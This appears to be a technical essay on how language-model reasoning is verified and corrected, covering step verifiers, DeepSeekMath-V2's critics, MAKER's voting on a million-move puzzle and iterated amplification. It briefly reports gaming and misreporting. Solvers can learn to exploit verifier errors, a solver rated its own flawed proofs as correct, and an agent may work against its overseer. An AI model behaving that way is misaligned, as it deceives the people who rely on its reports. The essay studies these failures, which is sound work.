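One test problem asks how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds that eat 5 kilograms a day each and two bulldogs that eat 3 kilograms each. Without a verifier, the small solver calculated 5 × 7 = 35 and 2 × 7 = 14, then answered 49. Both products are correct, so the calculator connected to the model could not prevent the mistake. With a verifier choosing among 100 solutions, the small solver gave the right answer, 147.

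The verifiers may not have followed the reasoning closely. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifiers often relied on rough signs of a good solution. The verifiers also learned to accept faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, because the labels marked those solutions as correct.

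### How the solver's accuracy affects the result

Let a be the share of the solver's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

ta / (ta + w(1 − a))

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 30% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier accepts 285 of the 300 right ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted answers are right. If the solver is right only 5% of the time, the verifier accepts about 48 of the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 33% of the accepted answers are right.

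In both cases, the verifier multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by t/w, which is 9.5 here. If the solver starts with 19 wrong answers for each right one, the answers the verifier accepts still include two wrong ones for each right one.

| Solver's answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right, if w = 10% | If w = 1% | If w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 30% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
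| 5% | 33% | 83% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 100% |

A verifier that works well on ordinary problems can therefore be nearly useless on very hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same. Those rates probably rise too, since mistakes in hard problems are harder to spot.

### Why more samples can lower accuracy

If a program returns the first answer that the verifier accepts, the number of attempts doesn't change these percentages. Best-of-N selection is different because it returns the highest-scoring answer, which can be wrong.

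Suppose a solver is right 30% of the time, and one in 1,000 of its solutions is wrong but gets a higher verifier score than any correct solution. Ten samples have a 97% chance of including a right answer, since 1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97, so more samples can add little. But the chance that N samples include a wrong solution that outscores every correct one is 1 − 0.999^N, which rises from 1% with ten samples to 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200.

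Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose up to 400 sampled solutions per problem and then fell. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer helped, because one misleading solution could no longer determine it. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

Training a solver to earn high scores from a verifier creates a similar risk. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that solvers trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the verifier's systematic errors without reasoning any better.

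### Scoring each step

An answer verifier is trained on labels that show whether a solution is wrong, but not where the error is. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the errors. The solver and the main verifiers were versions of GPT-4, and the problems came from the MATH dataset.

The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. They knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current step verifier had rated highly, and retrained the verifier as labels came in. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

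The step verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these estimates. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08. The product slightly penalises long solutions, since 30 steps at 0.98 give only 0.55. However, using the lowest step estimate as the score instead made almost no difference to accuracy.

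The step verifier chose among 1,860 solutions per problem and picked one with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both the answer verifier and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from exams newer than the model's training data, with 100 samples per question, the step verifier scored 72.9%, the answer verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

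The two large verifiers had different training data, so this comparison alone doesn't show that step labels caused the improvement. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical sets of solutions, using the large step verifier in place of human labellers. Step labels again worked better than whole-solution labels. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found that the two kinds of label worked about equally well on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the earlier study's smaller number of step labels.

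The step verifier was also more robust to repeated sampling. On the easiest problems, the answer verifier's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, while the step verifier's did not.

In one of the paper's examples, the solver had to factor x⁴ + 4 and treated it as a difference of squares, writing (x² + 2)(x² − 2). The verifier flagged the step. In another example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The solver had to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. It counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and answered 1/6, and the verifier accepted the count. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour he received, and he can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

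### A judge that became too strict

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to get a step verifier. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a model to judge whole answers in the hope that it also learns to check the steps. Another approach is to prompt a general-purpose model to judge each step.

*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared the second method with the human labels in PRM800K. Overall, GPT-5-mini judged too few steps sound, and the problem got worse as solutions went on. The share of steps it called sound was 2.7 percentage points above the human figure in the first fifth of a solution and 32.2 points below it in the last fifth (59.9% compared with 92.1%).

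In the last fifth, GPT-5-mini flagged about 40% of steps when only about 8% were unsound, so at most about one flag in five could have been right. That is below the lowest break-even precision in Theron's experiment with doubt tags, though the models and problems differed. The paper suggests that the judge may become more likely to flag steps as the context grows, confuse a sound step with one close to the final answer, or judge late steps less accurately because they tend to be longer.

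LUCID is a method for correcting this bias. A program compares the judge's verdicts with a sample of expert labels, gives the judge a written description of how strict it has been, and prompts it to judge new steps again. On 1,000 steps, this reduced the gap between the share of steps GPT-5-mini judged sound and the share experts judged sound from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9, and raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%.

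Accuracy is misleading here because a judge that approved every step would score 91.6%, the share of steps that were sound. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, GPT-5-mini scored 57.1% before the feedback and 58.3% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. The feedback made the judge less strict but hardly improved its ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones. The labels may partly explain this, since the paper counts only positively marked steps as sound, and Lightman's labellers also used "neutral" for correct steps that made no progress.

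*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a ProcessBench finding that existing trained step verifiers usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general models prompted as critics.

### Rejecting a step and trying again

*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to verify their own steps. The solver stays unchanged. A small set of added weights, switched on only for checking, turns the same model into a verifier that accepts or rejects each new step of up to 2,048 tokens. If the verifier rejects a step, the program deletes it and the solver writes another from the same point. The solver can make up to eight attempts at a step, and the verifier can reject at most 12 steps per problem.

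To decide which steps are bad, the researchers had the solver continue many times from the same point and measured how often it reached the right answer. They call this chance "recoverability". Because the solver can correct itself as it continues, an error that it usually fixes lowers the score only slightly.

Recoverability is hard to measure one step at a time. In one solution it fell from 0.891 to 0.188, but the researchers couldn't distinguish the drop at any single step from chance. The average change per step was about 0.05, and detecting a change that small reliably would take roughly 1,600 continuations from each point. They therefore looked for the first step at which recoverability was clearly at least 30% below its starting value, and labelled that step as bad. They gave later steps no label, since recoverability there might have been low only because of earlier mistakes. They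 then trained the gate further, rewarding decisions that led to correct final answers.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Tokens compared with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54.5% | 25.1% | 56.7% | 1 |
| Trained gate rejects steps | 64.6% | 30.5% | 66.8% | 1.21–1.40 |
| Random rejection of steps | 54.5% | 20.9% | 60.3% | 1.14–1.26 |
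| External verifier rejects steps | 56.2% | 24.8% | 56.3% | 1.11–1.14 |
| Best of 8, answer verifier | 61.3% | 32.5% | 67.7% | 7.34–8.11 |
| Best of 8, step verifier | 54.6% | 24.2% | 58.1% | 7.34–8.11 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 62.4% | 30.2% | 70.6% | 7.34–8.11 |

The gate raised accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 points and used 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens. Random rejection performed much worse, so the gain came mostly from choosing which steps to reject. On one problem about filling a grid with numbers, Qwen3-14B's gate rejected a step based on a constraint that wasn't in the problem, and the solver then reached the right answer, 81.

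The existing step verifier hardly helped in best-of-eight selection and did worse than the existing answer verifier with all three solvers. Lightman and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their verifier was trained on solutions from the same solver it scored, while this one scored long reasoning from models it wasn't trained on.

Checking more often did not help either. With steps of 512 tokens, Qwen3-14B scored 54.4%, about the same as with no gate. Shorter steps give the gate more chances to reject good work or use up its allowed rejections. The method has so far been applied only to mathematics and three open models. Training requires problems with known answers and took about 200 hours per model on a multi-GPU server.

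### Checking the critic

Selection by final answer doesn't work for proofs, where the reasoning is the answer. For its model DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier to write criticism. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how it lists a proof's faults and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. During training, its reward for the score was

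1 − |its score − the expert's score|

The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the faults. DeepSeek added a second verifier, trained on experts' ratings of criticism, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating. The second verifier's average rating of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Some of that rise may reflect criticism that had only become more convincing to the second verifier.

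The solver had a similar problem. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it with the reward

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high if the solver's score for the proof is close to the verifier's and the faults the solver names are real. The table gives the highest reward available in each case.

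| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The solver gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for concealing it, and a higher one still for fixing it. Unlike SCoRe's bonus, which could in principle encourage deliberate mistakes, this reward gives the solver no incentive to make them, because even a correct proof with the worst possible self-assessment scores higher than a bad proof with an accurate one.

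As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. DeepSeek labelled new proofs automatically by running the verifier on each one many times and using the second check to confirm any faults it flagged. In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that they agreed well with experts' judgements.

For the hardest problems, the finished solver wrote and checked all the proofs itself. It started by writing 64 proofs for each problem and 64 assessments of each proof. The program then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its assessments, preferring those in which the solver had found faults, and the solver wrote a revised proof for each proof-assessment pair. This process repeated until a proof passed all 64 assessments, up to a maximum of 16 rounds.

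Human experts then graded the best proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

At this stage, the model had no outside information about whether its proofs were right, so the result shows that intrinsic self-correction can work on hard problems after suitable training. The process also required thousands of assessments per problem, far more than the one or two reviews in Huang and colleagues' tests. One model made all 64 checks, so they were not independent. If each check had a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, 64 independent checks would almost certainly find it, but a flaw that the model never recognises would pass every check. Such flaws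 seem to have been rare on these competition problems. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and the model could usually identify what was wrong with its proofs of the others.

### Tools that look instead of judging

A trained verifier predicts whether work is right, and it may miss the same errors as the solver. A program can check some properties directly, for example by running code to see whether it passes its tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned step verifier, which a solver can learn to exploit, from a program that tests a step against a stated rule.

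Links are an especially simple case. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited as sources. Depending on the model, between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't work. Between 3% and 13% had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and had probably never existed.

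The researchers then gave three models a tool that tries to open a link and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. The models could check their links and replace bad ones over several rounds. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another count in the paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were invented, so its remaining error rate is uncertain. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. It also can't check whether a working page supports the claim that cites it.

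In a preliminary test, the smaller gpt-5-nano called the same tool but often failed to act on its reports. The tool located errors exactly but left the repairs to the model, which kept proposing links already flagged as broken, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. In the end, 7.5% of the model's final links were still broken.

### A proof checker and the Unique Games Conjecture

The most reliable of these outside checks is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program can confirm that every step follows from the rules. Unless that program has a fault, Lean accepts no invalid proofs. This corresponds to the last column of the earlier table, where w = 0 and every accepted answer is right, however rarely the solver succeeds. Making more attempts takes more computing but doesn't make the accepted proofs less trustworthy.

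In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that one of its internal models had produced. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard. The proof has a Lean version, which made it possible to trust the result before people could follow the argument. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that almost nobody had yet understood the proof or the other 371 results published with it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found much of the written proof unclear.

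Some results in the release lacked this support. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean versions "could have issues". A Lean check also covers only the formal statement. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, about another OpenAI proof, that people still have to check what that statement means.

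The proof of the conjecture is strong evidence of what a model can achieve with a reliable checker, but it doesn't measure how well the model corrects itself unaided. Lean's verdict is external feedback, and the finished proof doesn't show how many drafts failed or whether the model or Lean found their errors. To measure self-correction, researchers would need the drafts from before the first Lean check and a record of the errors the model had already found in them.

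## Voting at every step of a million-move puzzle

Lean can reject every invalid step in a proof, but most tasks have no checker that reliable. A program can instead ask a model for the same step several times and accept an answer only once it leads every other answer by enough votes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues describe MAKER, a system that used this method to solve a 1,048,575-move puzzle without an error. Every move came from gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model.

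### One call for each move

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 1,048,575 for 20. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by the lab behind MAKER, cites an Apple study in which Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

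In MAKER, each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no other history. The strategy works for any even number of disks. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model outputs the move and the new position, which the program copies into the next prompt.

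For each move, the program samples replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

The program also discards replies that look unreliable before counting votes, a step the researchers call red-flagging. It rejects any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format. About one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens. The format check also tests content, rejecting any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

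### The chance that the right answer wins

Suppose that only two answers compete, and that each vote independently goes to the right one with probability p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The second probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the first, whatever n is. The total chances of a wrong win and a right win therefore have the same ratio, and since they add up to 1,

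P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of a perfect run is this probability raised to the power of s, the number of moves.

With p = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1. When an answer leads by three votes, the odds that it is right are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. Over the whole puzzle, that still gives an average of 1.08 wrong moves and a 34% chance of none. A lead of four votes raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of no wrong moves to 99%.

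| Lead required (k) | Perfect run if p = 0.9 | If p = 0.99 | If p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 35% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 97.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). At 99% accuracy, one more vote is therefore enough for a task 99 times as long, which is why k need grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. For a chance t of a perfect run, the smallest sufficient k is the first whole number that satisfies

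k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

With p = 0.99 and t = 0.95, k is 4 for 20 disks and only 7 for 40 disks, which take about a trillion moves. Every move needs its own vote, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s.

Voting would be much less efficient if each call made many moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that makes 500 moves gets them all right only 0.7% of the time. Most of the wrong replies would also differ from one another, so the program could wait a very long time for any answer to pull ahead.

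The right answer doesn't always need more than half of the votes, because wrong votes may be split among several answers. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a more general result for a program that draws a fixed number of samples m at each step and takes the most common answer. If there are at most A possible wrong answers, each at least γ less probable than the right one, the chance of any error in n steps stays below δ when

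m ≥ (2/γ²) ln(An/δ)

The length of the task again matters only through its logarithm, but a close contest is expensive. Halving γ quadruples the number of samples.

### The million-move run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves, then calculated that k = 3 would give gpt-4.1-mini at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. The formula gives k = 3 for error rates between about 0.02% and 0.36% per vote, which fits the figure of roughly one in 1,000. At exactly one in 1,000, the chance of a perfect run would be 99.9%.

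A vote takes about k/(2p − 1) samples on average, so the run needed just over three per move, or about 3.15 million. *Ingest*, a reader's notes on the paper, puts the cost at about $3,500, roughly a tenth of a cent per sample. The researchers calculated that more expensive reasoning models would have cost more overall, even with only one error-free call per move.

After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially. One move took 18 votes, but every decision was correct. The run would also have been perfect if the program had accepted the first answer to receive three votes.

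### Moves on which samples failed together

The formula assumes that votes are independent. To test this, the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. But this test could detect only a strong correlation, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors. If the model repeated one error in ten, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no repeats.

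If errors had been independent, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Red-flagging removed some of these shared errors, which helped more than the small drop it caused in the average error rate.

In one overlong reply, disk 1 lay on top of disk 2, but the model treated disk 2 as free to move, so it found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one. The model detected the contradiction, wrote several times that there might be a mistake, and rechecked the position, but it ran out of tokens without finding the cause. The program could discard the reply based on its length alone.

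The move that took 18 votes was more worrying because the wrong replies looked normal. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some replies mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg instead. Their votes were split because some listed disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and others at the top. The correct answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing with more samples.

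Both wrong positions passed the format check because they still contained every disk once. A program that enforced the rule about larger disks would have rejected them. For tasks with more such steps, the researchers suggest rewording the prompt between samples or using different models, but they needed neither here.

### Redundancy without recognition

No call in MAKER has to recognise a mistake in earlier work. If a vote had accepted a wrong position, later calls would have taken it as correct and continued from it. In the two-state model from the first section, voting reduces ε, the chance of going wrong at a step, from about one in 1,000 to one in a billion, but leaves ρ, the chance of getting back on track, at zero.

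This kind of correction is older than language models. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, showed how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. One design runs three copies of a machine and takes the majority of their outputs. The part that takes the majority can also fail, with probability ε. If each copy is independently wrong with probability η, the combined output is wrong with probability

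η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where the second bracket is the chance that at least two copies are wrong. With ε = 1% and η = 10%, the error rate falls to 3.7%. Repeating the procedure brings it down to just over 1%, but never below ε. If ε is 1/6 or more, repetition instead makes the output no better than a coin toss. The errors must also be independent, since otherwise they can accumulate from one stage to the next.

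Tripling the machine at every stage takes an impossible number of parts, about 3^160 for 160 stages. Von Neumann therefore proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of lines, with extra parts that bring the lines back toward the value most of them carry. For parts that fail 0.5% of the time, he estimated a 2.7% chance of malfunction with 1,000 lines and about 1.6 in ten billion with 10,000.

*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) summarises the resulting theory, in which redundancy need grow only logarithmically with circuit size but works only if the failure rate is below a threshold. The same is true of MAKER's voting, under easier conditions. An ordinary program counts the votes and almost never fails, so the error rate has no lower limit like ε. With two competing answers, a vote's error rate must be below 1/2 instead of 1/6.

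MAKER's reliability comes from repeating each subtask. Splitting up a task does not provide this protection by itself because, as *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out, agents that work on different subtasks are not redundant copies of one another.

### How correlated errors limit voting

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a simple model of correlated errors in which all samples fail together with probability ρε, where ε is the error rate of one sample and ρ here is the correlation between samples. More votes cannot reduce this probability. With ε = 0.1% and a correlation of 1%, one move in 100,000 would go wrong however large k was, or about ten moves in the 20-disk puzzle. A 95% chance of a perfect run would require a correlation below about one in 20,000. MAKER therefore depended on the puzzle having almost no moves that gpt-4.1-mini consistently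 gets wrong.

On other tasks, samples from one model can be nearly identical. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which models predicted how people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for over 99% of the simulated voters. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error rate for the worst-represented group.

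Using different models does not fully solve this, because their errors are correlated too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
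| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and, on HuggingFace, architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

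Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the agreement may not come from shared training. Either way, a wrong answer that models share can win a vote. But the figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, and don't show how often that happens. They also come from knowledge questions answered by models from early 2025 or before, and errors in carrying out small, explicit steps may be less similar.

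In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) nevertheless rely on independence when they apply step-by-step voting to business tasks such as processing financial documents. Their system sends each step to several different models and groups answers with the same meaning. They calculate that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%, and that up to 13 votes can reduce it to 3.4 errors per million steps. Even at that rate, the chance of completing MAKER's million moves without an error would be only about 3%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that systems count independent sources rather than votes when approving results.

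### Hard steps in a less regular puzzle

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle on which step-by-step voting failed after far fewer moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers must swap sides on a row of 2n + 1 cells. With 12 of each colour, this takes 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most of these moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time.

On such a step, more voting can make the right answer less likely to win. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning under the formula with k = 3, but only 1.7% with k = 10. With k = 3, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers of each colour and in 16% with 12.

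The usual cause was a miscount. When a checker joined a long block of the same colour, o4-mini often left one out, so the new board was too short. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red-flagging can catch errors that a model is confident about. But they tested voting without red-flagging, and a parser that counted checkers, as MAKER's parser counted disks, would reject a board of the wrong length. Their results are therefore clearer evidence of a weakness in voting than in the full MAKER system.

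Their own method, LEAD, gives the model more context at difficult points. It first samples several one-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it prompts the model for eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the previous one. It discards any sequence that conflicts with moves already made, then chooses the next move by vote.

A model can fail at a move when it starts there but succeed when it starts from an earlier position. On one move with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move and every time when it started two moves earlier. This is a limitation of MAKER's idea of giving each call as little context as possible.

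LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate to 100% with 11 checkers of each colour and to 56% with 12, using about four times as many tokens as voting alone. But it checks further only when the first answers disagree, so it does not catch a mistake they all share. With GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers of each colour, shared mistakes were so frequent that the researchers had to increase the number of first answers to 70.

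The models struggled with mostly different moves, which suggests that mixing models would help more on this puzzle than the leaderboard results imply. GPT-5.2 was the newest model tested, so it is unclear how many moves the strongest models of late 2026 still struggle with.

### Tasks without a fixed plan or a complete record

The Tower of Hanoi also suits MAKER because the position and the previous move contain everything the next call needs. In most work, one call has to summarise what it has done for the next, and any detail it leaves out can be lost for good. Anchan and Sen call this loss a handoff tax and weigh it against the errors that a growing context causes. They measured both effects in a bookkeeping task where some entries depended on much earlier ones, and predicted that splitting the work into five-step pieces would help once the task reached about ten steps. The split system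 did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the three lengths they tested.

Each move also has one correct answer, so a program can tell when several replies agree. Voting is less useful when a task has many acceptable answers. For example, *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples gained only 2.0 and 0.5 percentage points on two such benchmarks.

The researchers chose the puzzle to test execution rather than planning. They gave MAKER the strategy, and they acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code could carry it out. A comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues, described by Anchan and Sen, shows how much a good plan can matter. Splitting a task the way an expert designed raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while six systems that organised the work automatically failed at the same task.

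Meyerson and colleagues took a first step towards planning by having gpt-4.1-mini decide how to break up multiplication problems, with votes on both the breakdown and the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication is much easier to plan than an open-ended project because it has one right answer and well-known ways to divide the work.

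## Subcalls in recursive schemes

MAKER's calls formed a single chain, and ordinary code set each call's task. In a recursive scheme, a model call can divide its own task, hand the parts to further calls and combine their results. Each of those calls can do the same, so the calls form a tree. An error can start anywhere in the tree, but it makes the final answer wrong only if every call above it passes it on.

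### Iterated amplification

AI safety researchers proposed such a scheme before language models could carry it out. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted to train models on tasks too large for a person to do or judge, such as designing a transit system. They assumed that a person could still divide the task into parts and combine the answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could split this into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. These parts could be split further, down to questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

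In iterated amplification, a human overseer receives a question, puts several subquestions to copies of a model, and writes an answer after reading the replies. Researchers then train the model to give the overseer's answer directly, without the subquestions. At first the model answers at random, so the overseer can answer only questions that are easy enough to answer alone. Each round of training makes the model a slightly better assistant, so the overseer can answer slightly harder questions in the next round. After many rounds, the model's answers should approximate those of a very large team of copies of the overseer.

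This training does not give the model any known answers. If the overseer misses an error in a reply, the error can enter the answer the model is trained to imitate, and later rounds may build on it.

### Ten decisions that each fail 1% of the time

Christiano described in 2016 how failures compound in recursive schemes. Suppose a decision combines ten smaller ones, each of which fails 1% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The combined decision then fails 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% of the time. If ten such decisions feed into a larger one, that one fails 63% of the time, and one more level raises the failure rate above 99.99%.

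Christiano considered failures worse than arithmetic slips. In his model, an agent works against the overseer with probability ε and otherwise behaves well, so a remedy has to work even if the failed agent argues for a bad answer.

His remedy, reliability amplification, uses three agents. They discuss the decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. A program picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If two or three agents have failed, the group probably fails too, but as with von Neumann's three copies of a machine, the chance of this is only about 3ε². The important case is a single failed agent, which has a chance of about 3ε. If c is the chance that its proposal wins, the group fails with a probability of about

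3εc + 3ε²

If the two good agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, c is 1/3, and the group fails about as often as a single agent. If they always can, c is zero and only the 3ε² term remains. Christiano hoped for this reduction from ε to order ε², but thought a partial improvement more likely.

The improvement from voting has to outweigh the tenfold increase in the failure rate from combining decisions. With c = 0, ten decisions by such groups fail about 0.3% of the time, which is better than the original 1%. With c = 0.1, each group fails 0.32% of the time and the ten decisions fail 3.2% of the time, so errors still grow from level to level. A second round of voting among groups would bring this back to about 1%, but would take three times as much computation. The agents also spend time arguing that they could have spent on the decision, so dividing the task has to add more ability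 than voting takes away.

### What the agents have to be able to do

The scheme also needs the good agents to agree, which is harder when a question has many good answers than it is in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't agree on one, no vote can reduce the chance of a bad answer below 1%.

When a task requires a series of decisions, three good agents may each have a different plan, and choosing one agent's first step commits the group to a plan that only that agent understands. If that agent fails later, the others can't take over, so the agents need to write a shared plan that any of them could continue.

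The agents must also have roughly equal abilities. A failed agent that is much more capable than the other two could propose an action whose faults they can't see.

One objection is that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If an agent usually fails on an input, voting makes failure more likely, as on the few Checkers Jumping moves that o4-mini usually got wrong. Christiano treats these inputs as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

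### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five toy problems, with a program in place of the human. In one problem, a permutation σ rearranges 64 items, and the model has to find where an item x ends up after σ is applied k times. To find σ⁸(x), the program queries the model for y = σ⁴(x) and then for σ⁴(y). If the model answers questions about σ⁴ correctly 99% of the time, both answers are right about 98% of the time.

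The researchers found that the program and model together were slightly less accurate at one depth than the model alone was one level down, because several subanswers had to be right at once. This loss did not grow uncontrollably, and the models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on known answers.

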